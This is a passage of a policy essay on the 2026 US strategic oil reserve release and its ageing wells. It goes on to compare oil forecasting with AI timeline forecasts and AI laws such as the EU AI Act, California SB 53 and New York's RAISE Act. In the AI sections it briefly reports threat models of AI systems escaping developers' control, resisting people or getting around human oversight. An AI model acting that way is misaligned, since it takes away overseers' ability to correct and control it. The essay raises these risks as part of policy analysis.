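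Public oil stocks also discourage private ones. A company might buy oil at $70 and store it in the hope of selling it for $120 in a crisis, but it will store less if it expects the government to sell enough to hold the price to $95. The economists Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams made this argument in 1982. It implies that each barrel the government stores adds less than a barrel to the country's total stocks.

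A 1974 rule that made companies sell spare crude to their rivals discouraged private storage, because companies could no longer be sure of keeping the profit on oil they had saved for a shortage. This is a decent reason for a public stock, although better policy would have reduced the need for one.

### The 2026 release

After the war began in late February 2026, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Roughly 20 percent of the oil the world uses had passed through it before the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strategic petroleum reserve drops to lowest level since 1983 amid Iran fallout*. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history. The United States agreed to provide 172 million of them, which the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said would take about 120 days,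 according to Xinhua's *U.S. strategic oil reserve falls below 300 mln barrel to 43-year low* (2026).

The release of 400 million barrels was small compared with the lost supply. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait, so the release could replace that traffic for about 20 days. The actual shortfall was smaller because some Gulf oil could leave by pipeline. But shipments were still restricted in August, even though the United States and Iran had reached a ceasefire deal in June that was supposed to reopen the strait.

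American deliveries also ran late. The US strategic reserve started at 415.4 million barrels in mid-March (Avcioglu, 2026, *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982*). The table gives the government's weekly figures from then on.

| Date in 2026 | Oil in the reserve (million barrels) | Fall since mid-March |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 415.4 | |
| 24 April | 397.9 | 17.5 |
| 12 June | 340.3 | 75.1 |
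| 10 July | 316.5 | 98.9 |
| 14 August | 293.4 | 122.0 |
| 30 October | 282.2 | 133.2 |
| 27 November | 270.5 | 144.9 |

By 10 July, when the 120 days ended, the reserve had released 57 percent of the promised oil. In May, the busiest month, it delivered 1.3 million barrels a day, less than a third of the design rate. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the equipment and how much from companies' reluctance to take the oil on the terms offered.

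The reserve's level at the end of October was the lowest since October 1982, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve lowest since 1982* (2026). The November figure, from EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026), matches the record low of 270.5 million barrels given in S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026). That low dates from 1982, when the government was still filling the caverns for the first time. Another 27 million barrels remain to be released, which would leave about 243 million.

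The department is lending this oil, and borrowers are to return about 20 percent more within a year, according to Transport Topics' *U.S. Oil Reserve Hits 43-Year Low*. A company that borrows 100 barrels when oil costs $100 a barrel has to return 120, so it gains if it can buy the replacements for less than $83 each. The government doesn't have to ask Congress for money to refill the reserve, and companies will borrow as long as they expect the price to fall. If every borrower returns what it owes, about 206 million barrels will come back, and the reserve will hold more than it did before the war.

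That assumes the caverns can take the oil fast enough. At the filling rate the department estimated for December 2025, 0.44 million barrels a day, adding 206 million barrels would take over 15 months. The rate should improve once the Big Hill site in Texas, which was closed for construction, reopens. If the war drags on, the borrowers will also be buying replacement oil in a tight market, which would push the price up.

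### What the release did to prices

Patrick De Haan, an analyst at the price tracker GasBuddy, said only that "it is some impact" when asked whether American gasoline would have cost more in 2026 without the release, according to CBS News' *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve is at its lowest point since 1983*. In July 2022, during a smaller shock, the US Treasury estimated that releases by the United States and its partners had cut the price of gasoline by 17 to 42 cents a gallon.

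A rough calculation for 2026 gives a similar answer. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026) reports that IEA members had put about 325 million barrels on the market by 7 October. That is about 1.5 million barrels a day, or 1.5 percent of world use. If losing 1 percent of supply raises the price by 5 to 10 percent in the short run, oil would have cost 7.5 to 15 percent more without the release. At the $92 a barrel that oil reached on 1 September, the difference is $7 to $14 a barrel, or about 17 to 33 cents a gallon.

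The calculation would overstate the effect if companies had stored the released oil in their own tanks, but there is little sign of that in American data. In late November, commercial crude stocks were 5.3 million barrels lower than a year earlier, while the reserve was 141.2 million barrels lower.

Cheaper oil is also worth less to the United States as a whole than it was in 1979. When the country imported heavily, much of what Americans saved from a lower price was money that foreign producers would have earned. Now that it is a net exporter, most of what American drivers save would have gone to American oil companies. The remaining benefits are a smaller risk of recession and help for allies that still import oil.

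The American reserve contains only crude oil, and by autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tankers, and that diesel prices had reached records in many countries. On 7 October the IEA's members agreed to finish the release as soon as possible and to prioritize diesel. They still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, including more than 200 million of diesel. In 2018 GAO made recommendations on studying American reserves of refined fuel, and the Energy Department rejected one of them.

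### Ageing wells and a shrinking repair project

The reserve was in poor condition when the war began. GAO finished its audit in May 2026, just as the largest withdrawals began. It reported that the department put the sites' effective delivery rate in December 2025 at 2.7 million barrels a day, 61 percent of the design rate. More than a quarter of the oil could not be withdrawn because of construction and closed caverns.

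The department had found in 2014 that much of the equipment was past its 25-year design life. In 2016 it planned to repair all four sites, finishing between 2022 and 2024 at a cost of up to $1.4 billion. It now expects to finish a much smaller project at three sites in early 2028. It dropped the fourth site, West Hackberry in Louisiana, where most caverns have only one well, so the oil is stuck if that well fails. It also bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for work it later cancelled, and is paying to store it. The pandemic and the 2022 release caused some of the delay, but GAO also blames poor planning and a contractor whose work included valve controls installed too high to reach without a ladder.

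The wells may be the bigger risk, but the project hardly touched them. Oil and gas wells normally last 20 to 30 years, and all but one of the reserve's wells are at least 38 years old. At Big Hill, more than 70 percent of the wells are moderately to severely deformed. In May 2024 a well at the Bryan Mound site failed without warning, and the department estimates the loss at up to 400,000 barrels.

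Staff told GAO that they were holding the sites together with "Band-Aids". The listed overdue major repairs would cost about $230 million, and from 2014 to 2025 the department committed an average of $11 million a year to such work. The $230 million understates what the sites need, but it is less than 1 percent of the value, at $80 a barrel, of the oil they held in December 2025.

Politics probably explains the neglect better than money does. Corn growers defend the ethanol mandate because they profit from it, but the reserve benefits everyone a little, in years nobody can predict. Postponing a pump repair loses no votes until an emergency, and selling oil raises money at once. Even a measure worth having in any future can decay if no organised group depends on it.

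### No agreed size

The United States has not settled how much oil it wants to store. In 1979, GAO called the optimal size of the reserve extremely difficult to determine. It urged the Department of Energy to reassess the question in 2006 and 2014, and in 2018 it asked Congress to set a target, which Congress has not done. President Trump wants the reserve full, which would have cost about $20 billion before the war. Congress appropriated $171 million, enough for about 2 million barrels, and existing law still requires the sale of 92.6 million barrels by 2031.

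The government could base a target for the reserve's size on the emergencies it is supposed to cover, without forecasting American oil output. Meeting the American share of two releases as large as the one in 2026 would take 344 million barrels. The original design assumed that operators could withdraw up to 90 percent of a site's oil, so the reserve would have to hold about 380 million. It held more than that before the war. After the present release, it will have enough for one more of the same size. Without a target, nobody can judge whether that is acceptable or which of the ageing caverns are worth repairing.

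### When to open the reserve

Presidents have used their discretion in ways that are hard to predict. Bush waited more than five months in 1990–91. In September 2000, six weeks before an election, President Bill Clinton ordered a loan of 30 million barrels, although no foreign supplier had cut off the country. Economists have long suggested replacing some of this discretion with a trigger, a condition written in advance that brings a rule or power into force when met. Companies would then know when the government would sell, and politicians could not save the oil for a politically convenient time.

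A simple price trigger would work badly for releasing emergency oil. Suppose the rule had been to sell a million barrels a day whenever oil cost more than $100. Oil stayed around that price from 2011 to 2014, so a full reserve could have been empty within two years, without any sudden interruption large enough to justify the sales. The government would have used its emergency stock to hold down an ordinary market price.

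A trigger based only on lost supply can fail in the opposite way. Under the IEA's founding agreement, members were to cut consumption and share oil if they lost 7 percent of their supply. The Iranian revolution reduced their supply by less than that, yet the price of oil more than doubled. Members have never used this trigger and have instead agreed on each joint release separately.

Requiring both conditions would avoid the worst of these errors. For example, a rule could start sales when an event removes 2 percent of world supply and the price rises by a third within three months. This rule would have opened the reserve soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again in March 2026, and kept it closed in 2008, when demand was driving the price. It is unclear whether the rule would have opened the reserve in 2022, because most Russian oil was sold to other buyers. A president might therefore still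 need the power to override the rule, with a public explanation. The Energy Department told GAO in 2026 that it was working on recommendations for release triggers to put into law.

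## 2022–2026: AI timeline forecasts and how far the oil comparison holds

Governments can see when a war has closed a shipping route, but they would find it harder to tell when very powerful AI has arrived, because forecasters define it differently and expect it at very different times. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had put a broader milestone at about 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

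### Extending a trend

The simplest AI forecasts extend a past trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. The longest was about an hour and a half in April 2026, and on 8 May METR published a figure of just over three hours for a newer model. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would let a company do without human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

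These three work at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If that excess doubles every D months, the wait until uplift rises from its present level U to the level V that makes human programmers dispensable is

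D × log₂((V − 1) ÷ (U − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the formula gives May 2028.

| Change to the estimates | Date the formula gives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift 40 instead of 20 | October 2028 |
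| Uplift now 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling every ten months instead of five | early 2030 |

Hubbert's formula for the oil peak works much like an AI timeline forecast. Both divide the logarithm of the remaining growth by the growth rate. A vague definition of the target AI capability therefore shifts the forecast date by only a few months, just as a rough estimate of total oil had little effect on Hubbert's date. Both methods depend on the trend continuing, and American oil output eventually departed from Hubbert's curve.

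The starting point is also disputed. In an internal survey in April 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put their uplift at 4 on average. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement between the two.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

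A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will help to build its successors. Forecasters who include it use models with a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and so leads to still better AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe an influential model of this kind by Tom Davidson. They consider it mainly useful for showing that whether forecasters predict gradual or sudden change depends largely on how quickly they think AI can take over researchers' work.

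The November forecast came from a model of this kind. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those that matched this figure. In the middle case, AI that could replace the human researchers arrived in February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

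This evidence is weaker than the number of methods suggests, because most of them start from figures about one company, and some of those figures are its employees' impressions. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only about 1.2. The article's model, with its most aggressive settings, had given a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November less than a 4 percent chance. Either something the model rated very unlikely happened, or the model or the measurement is wrong. The article says so and discusses where the model might have gone wrong.

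Other forecasters doubt that such an acceleration is close. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 percent chance. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on ordinary questions, gave it 8 percent.

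### Asking people

Survey answers need a good deal of processing to produce a forecast date. In the largest series of surveys, AI researchers give a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

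The wording of the question matters more. In the 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to use a stricter definition. The system must be on sale to the public and outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute asked its monthly panel how likely it was that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent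 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the panel's unconditional forecast reaches even odds only after 2050. The same answers are still compatible with a substantial chance of arrival within fifteen years, which matters most to anyone writing rules.

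| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | The site's own test, easier than most definitions | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work at limited cost | 2050, if it happens this century |
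| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A leading AI company would sooner lose its programmers than AI coding | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one median per author) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |

The different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. AI could run a laboratory's research before it could do a lawyer's or a nurse manager's job at a competitive price. But in November Lifland and his co-authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, except that the panel's also limits cost.

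A single median also hides each forecaster's uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80 percent range for the end of human programming at a leading company ran from June 2027 to 2070. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends taking such ranges literally. It gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 percent range from three to a hundred years away, and argues that nobody is justified in holding a narrow range while well-informed people continue to disagree.

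### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how quickly AI will spread. They expect it to take decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool before they profit from it. Productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after American factories began to install electric motors. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the date when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

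The evidence on how quickly AI will be adopted is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and software doesn't need new wiring. A sufficiently capable system might also help firms to adopt it. But only 5.7 percent of work tasks involved AI at the end of 2025, and AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

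A slow spread is reassuring to regulators about only some harms. Job losses need wide adoption, so governments would see them coming. An AI system that helps someone build a weapon, or escapes its developer's control, could do harm while only one company has it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

For a long time, the dates AI researchers forecast for human-level AI hardly got closer. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 review of old predictions found that forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, though the review had few predictions to go on. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050, which is close to what the 2026 panel said. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed researchers in 2019 who had answered an earlier survey and found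 that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

Forecast timelines then shortened quickly. The forecast in the researchers' survey moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. Forethought notes that "long timelines" once meant that such AI was at least thirty years away, and that many people who hold them now expect it in ten or twenty.

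Recent forecasts that somebody can already check have erred in both directions.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by spring 2026 |
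| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI overtaking radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton: by 2021 | Did not happen |
| AI smarter than any human | Elon Musk: by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |

Todd, a writer on AI who scored his own forecasts alongside other people's, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. What company leaders promised within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, among five settled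 predictions. That tracker follows only eleven forecasts, chosen because they were high-profile.

The two scorecards are more consistent than they seem. Todd's cases are mostly about test scores and revenue, which forecasters expected to rise more slowly than they did. The failures in the Ledger are mostly about AI taking over jobs, which famous people predicted too early. This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI improves quickly but spreads slowly, though with so few settled cases it could also be chance.

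*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast with a record to examine, described month by month how AI might overtake people during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. By August, with more data, they put it at 70 to 90 percent. They were grading their own forecast, but they published their misses, including an error in a graph. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also finds that Kokotajlo got most things right in a 2021 post about the next five years, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is one of his co-authors.

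In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups disagreed about the distant questions throughout. Three years later, they had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions with known answers, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant questions. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on conventional questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far that success extends to unusual ones.

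### Where the comparison with oil holds

AI timelines and oil depletion forecasts have a similar weakness in their definitions. In the 1970s people treated proved reserves as all the oil there was. People now treat "artificial general intelligence" as one event, though forecasters use the term for at least half a dozen. The confusion affects policy. In planning exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined the term and how much time they thought they had.

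Many of the forecasters also have something to gain. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips benefits if investors believe such forecasts. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher gave the company's forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true by early 2027. Uprety's *Peak Robot*, an essay comparing AI with peak oil, discusses the argument that companies gain even from frightening predictions, because they present themselves as the only people able to prevent the disaster. Sceptics of short timelines may have interests of their own, such as avoiding regulation.

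But a forecaster's interest in the outcome doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In the 1977 dispute over natural gas, the industry had an obvious interest in claiming that gas would be plentiful at a higher price, and it was much closer to the truth than the Carter administration. When a forecaster has such an interest, the sensible response is to check the evidence behind the forecast. This is harder with AI because the companies hold much of the evidence privately.

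Forecasts also help to win support for policies. Officials declassified the CIA's oil study because it supported Carter's energy plan. The AI Futures Project accompanies its November forecast with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, which it describes as "incredibly urgent". The forecasters seem to believe their numbers, and they have revised them in both directions. After Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, his date for the end of human programming moved out to late 2029, then came forward to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Still, people who want a pause for other reasons will find the shortest timeline the most useful to quote.

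Naming a memorable year can also damage forecasters' credibility. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Much of the press reported 2027 as a firm prediction. Forethought expects people to call the whole group discredited if that year passes uneventfully, much as Carter's warning about the end of the 1980s made it easier to dismiss later warnings about energy.

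### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between oil and AI is that rising prices helped correct oil shortages, but no similar correction happens as AI becomes more dangerous. When oil became scarce, its price rose, so drivers used less and companies looked for more. This didn't require anyone to agree with a forecast, and it produced a glut within seven years of the Iranian revolution. The price of AI doesn't rise to reflect the risk of a catastrophe, because the people who would suffer from one aren't parties to the sale. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and faster progress.

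Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, a chip shortage, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as other things that could halt AI progress. Only public backlash and regulation respond to danger, and they depend on people noticing it in time. A chip shortage would slow a safe technology as much as a dangerous one.

AI companies can also change the date forecasters are trying to predict. Energy ministers could not change how much gas lay under Texas, although oil exporters could decide how much to pump and did so in 1973. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could, and its November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow down, 2027 will pass without the predicted AI, but the forecasts will not have been wrong, because they assumed no slowdown. It will be very difficult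 afterwards to tell whether a forecast was wrong or whether people acted on it.

Mistakes about oil were expensive, but governments could correct them. A government that did too little in 1973 faced queues and a recession, and could then build a stockpile. A 2026 article in Resources argued that there may be no second attempt with AI, because a superintelligent system that has escaped human control is unlikely to submit to it again. This holds if AI systems can become able and inclined to resist people. Those who regard AI as a normal technology doubt that they can, and would expect errors with AI to be about as repairable as errors with oil. This difference between oil and AI is important, but it depends on one side's view of the disputed question.

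AI forecasts have also erred in both directions, whereas nearly all the 1970s forecasters of American energy use guessed too high. An official who had cut every energy projection for 2000 by a fifth would have done better than the experts. No such rule of thumb is available for AI, because forecasters have been too early about radiologists and too late about mathematics. A regulator who assumed that alarming dates are always exaggerated would have been badly surprised by AI's progress in mathematics in 2026.

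### Two readings of the record

The energy record can be read as a warning against alarm about AI. Malthus expected hunger, Jevons expected British decline, *The Limits to Growth* expected collapse, and Carter expected oil output to stop growing in the 1980s. Each extended a trend and underestimated how people would adapt. Governments that acted on such forecasts spent $1.7 billion on a reactor that never ran and built a plant that defaulted on a $1.5 billion loan. Alarm also distracted people from existing harm. Uprety argues that asking whether oil would run out kept people from asking what burning it would do to the climate, and that fear of future machines now distracts them from AI's present effects on workers and the environment.

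Supporters of this reading tend to miss that if the oil record teaches them never to bet against human ingenuity, they ought to find short AI timelines more believable. Malthus and the others underestimated technology, and an AI timeline is a forecast of how fast technology will advance. The record doesn't always favor ingenuity, since the nuclear boom that planners expected never came. But it does count against concluding that people will be unable to cope with a change just because it is coming.

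The other reading comes from climate economics, where Martin Weitzman argued in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2014) that a small chance of a ruined planet can by itself justify strong action. The article in *Resources* applies this argument to AI, where its author thinks catastrophe is possible within years instead of decades. He doesn't claim to know how likely that is, but he thinks even a small chance is enough to justify strong action.

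The argument depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an event costing $1 trillion has a 10 percent chance, and that each tenfold increase in the loss makes the event one-fifth as likely.

| Loss | Chance if five times rarer at each step | Expected loss | Chance if fifty times rarer at each step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
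| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | 2% | $200 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.4% | $400 billion | 0.004% | $4 billion |

If the risk from AI has what statisticians call a fat tail, the rarest disasters contribute most to the total risk, and a government that plans only for likely outcomes ignores most of it. If the risk does not have a fat tail, the government can safely leave the extremes out. Nobody has the data to say which is true of AI, but few forecasters consider serious harm a remote possibility. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of ruin.

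Even if the tail is fat, the argument doesn't justify every precaution. A precaution is worth at most the expected loss multiplied by the share of the risk it removes. Given a 1 percent chance of losing $100 trillion, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to $100 billion. Precautions can also carry extreme risks. Breeder reactors, intended as insurance against a uranium shortage, would have spread trade in plutonium. A rule that concentrated the most powerful AI in a few hands might face a similar objection.

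Weitzman's reasoning would have been a weak defence of synthetic fuels in 1977. Running out of energy would have been ruinous, but a real shortage would have come on gradually, and high prices would have started to correct it. Whether the argument is stronger for AI depends on how sudden and how permanent the damage could be, and *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* differ most on this point.

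### One run of history

The energy record covers only one course of events. If American engineers had not learned to fracture shale cheaply, or if the Iranian revolution had spread to Saudi Arabia, people might now praise some of the measures that look foolish. People also study the 1970s because the forecasts failed so badly, which makes disputed forecasts in general look worse than they are.

A single outcome is much stronger evidence about a confident forecaster than about a cautious one. Suppose one adviser had told Carter that the chance of a lasting shortage was 90 percent, another had said 2 percent, and he trusted them equally. After no shortage came, he should have given the first adviser only about a 9 percent chance of having been the better judge, down from 50. If the first adviser had said 20 percent, the figure would have fallen only to 45 percent, yet a 20 percent risk would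 have been ample reason to take some precautions. The public warnings of 1977 mostly sounded as confident as the 90 percent forecast, so the record fairly counts against them, but it doesn't show that moderate worry about energy was mistaken. The many failed forecasts also weren't many independent tests, because the forecasters shared assumptions about growth and prices.

Some AI forecasters will soon face a sharper test. A reader might start with 50 percent trust in Lifland and his co-authors and 50 percent in someone who gave a 1 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If 2028 begins without such AI, and development has continued without a deliberate slowdown, the reader should lower their trust in Lifland and his co-authors to between 26 and 40 percent. The experts who said 2050 will not face a comparable test for a long time.

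## 2023–2026: AI laws and proposals sorted by the timeline they depend on

No AI law in force names a year in which very powerful AI will exist. Lawmakers' expectations about progress appear instead in details such as amounts of computation, definitions, reporting deadlines and the dates on which duties begin. Companies do the same in their proposals. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* distinguishes people who see AI as a normal technology that ordinary policy can handle from people who expect superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. It recommends almost no new regulation for AI at about today's level.

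### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A smaller part covers general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, and relies on a compute threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it for serious risks, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that ignore them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

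The threshold contains a forecast, because it picks out dangerous models only while dangerous abilities need that much computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Suppose they cut the requirement to a third every year (an invented rate). A model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would have an equal in 2026 that took

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations,

which is far below the line. Training budgets have meanwhile grown so fast that crossing the line has become ordinary. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than thirty models above it by the middle of 2025. A fixed number therefore comes to cover models that worry nobody, while cheap equals of once-alarming models escape it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the speed-up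 in AI research.

The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member governments can object within three months. It can also apply the duties to a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

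On a short timeline, the threshold covers the leading models, but the Commission could amend it too late to catch a dangerous new model that was cheap to train. On a long timeline, the threshold would eventually burden many firms whose models are harmless, unless the Commission used its power to amend it.

The EU also asks companies for their timelines directly. Under a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, each signatory estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. A wrong estimate has little consequence because no duty starts or stops on the estimated date.

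The closest parallel in energy policy is the separate fuel economy standard for light trucks, which served its purpose less well as families bought sport utility vehicles. Regulators could measure how much fuel those vehicles burned, but nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is. The Commission therefore has to use a substitute, and any substitute will become less accurate over time.

EU duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to begin in August 2026. The EU agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The delay makes sense if AI changes slowly enough for the standards to still fit when they are finished. If the forecasters who expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 are right, the standards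 will cover technology that companies no longer use. On either timeline, job applicants and borrowers go without these protections during the delay.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

Rules that only require companies to report information commit a government to less, since it can use the information however AI develops. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report to the government when training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so the drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous in biology. Companies had to report their plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to keep them up to date. President Donald Trump revoked the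 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished its reporting rule.

California has since restored part of this. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The clause on models that a company uses internally most clearly anticipates fast progress. It requires the company to consider whether such a model could get around human oversight, and to send the state a summary of its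 risk assessments, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the California law closely but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

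On a long timeline, the two laws take up some staff time at a few large companies. On a short timeline, they would give officials early notice of trouble but no power to stop a dangerous model. The penalties are also weak. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million line and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Both laws are probably worth having on either timeline, mainly because complying takes little work, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within two years will think they do far too little.

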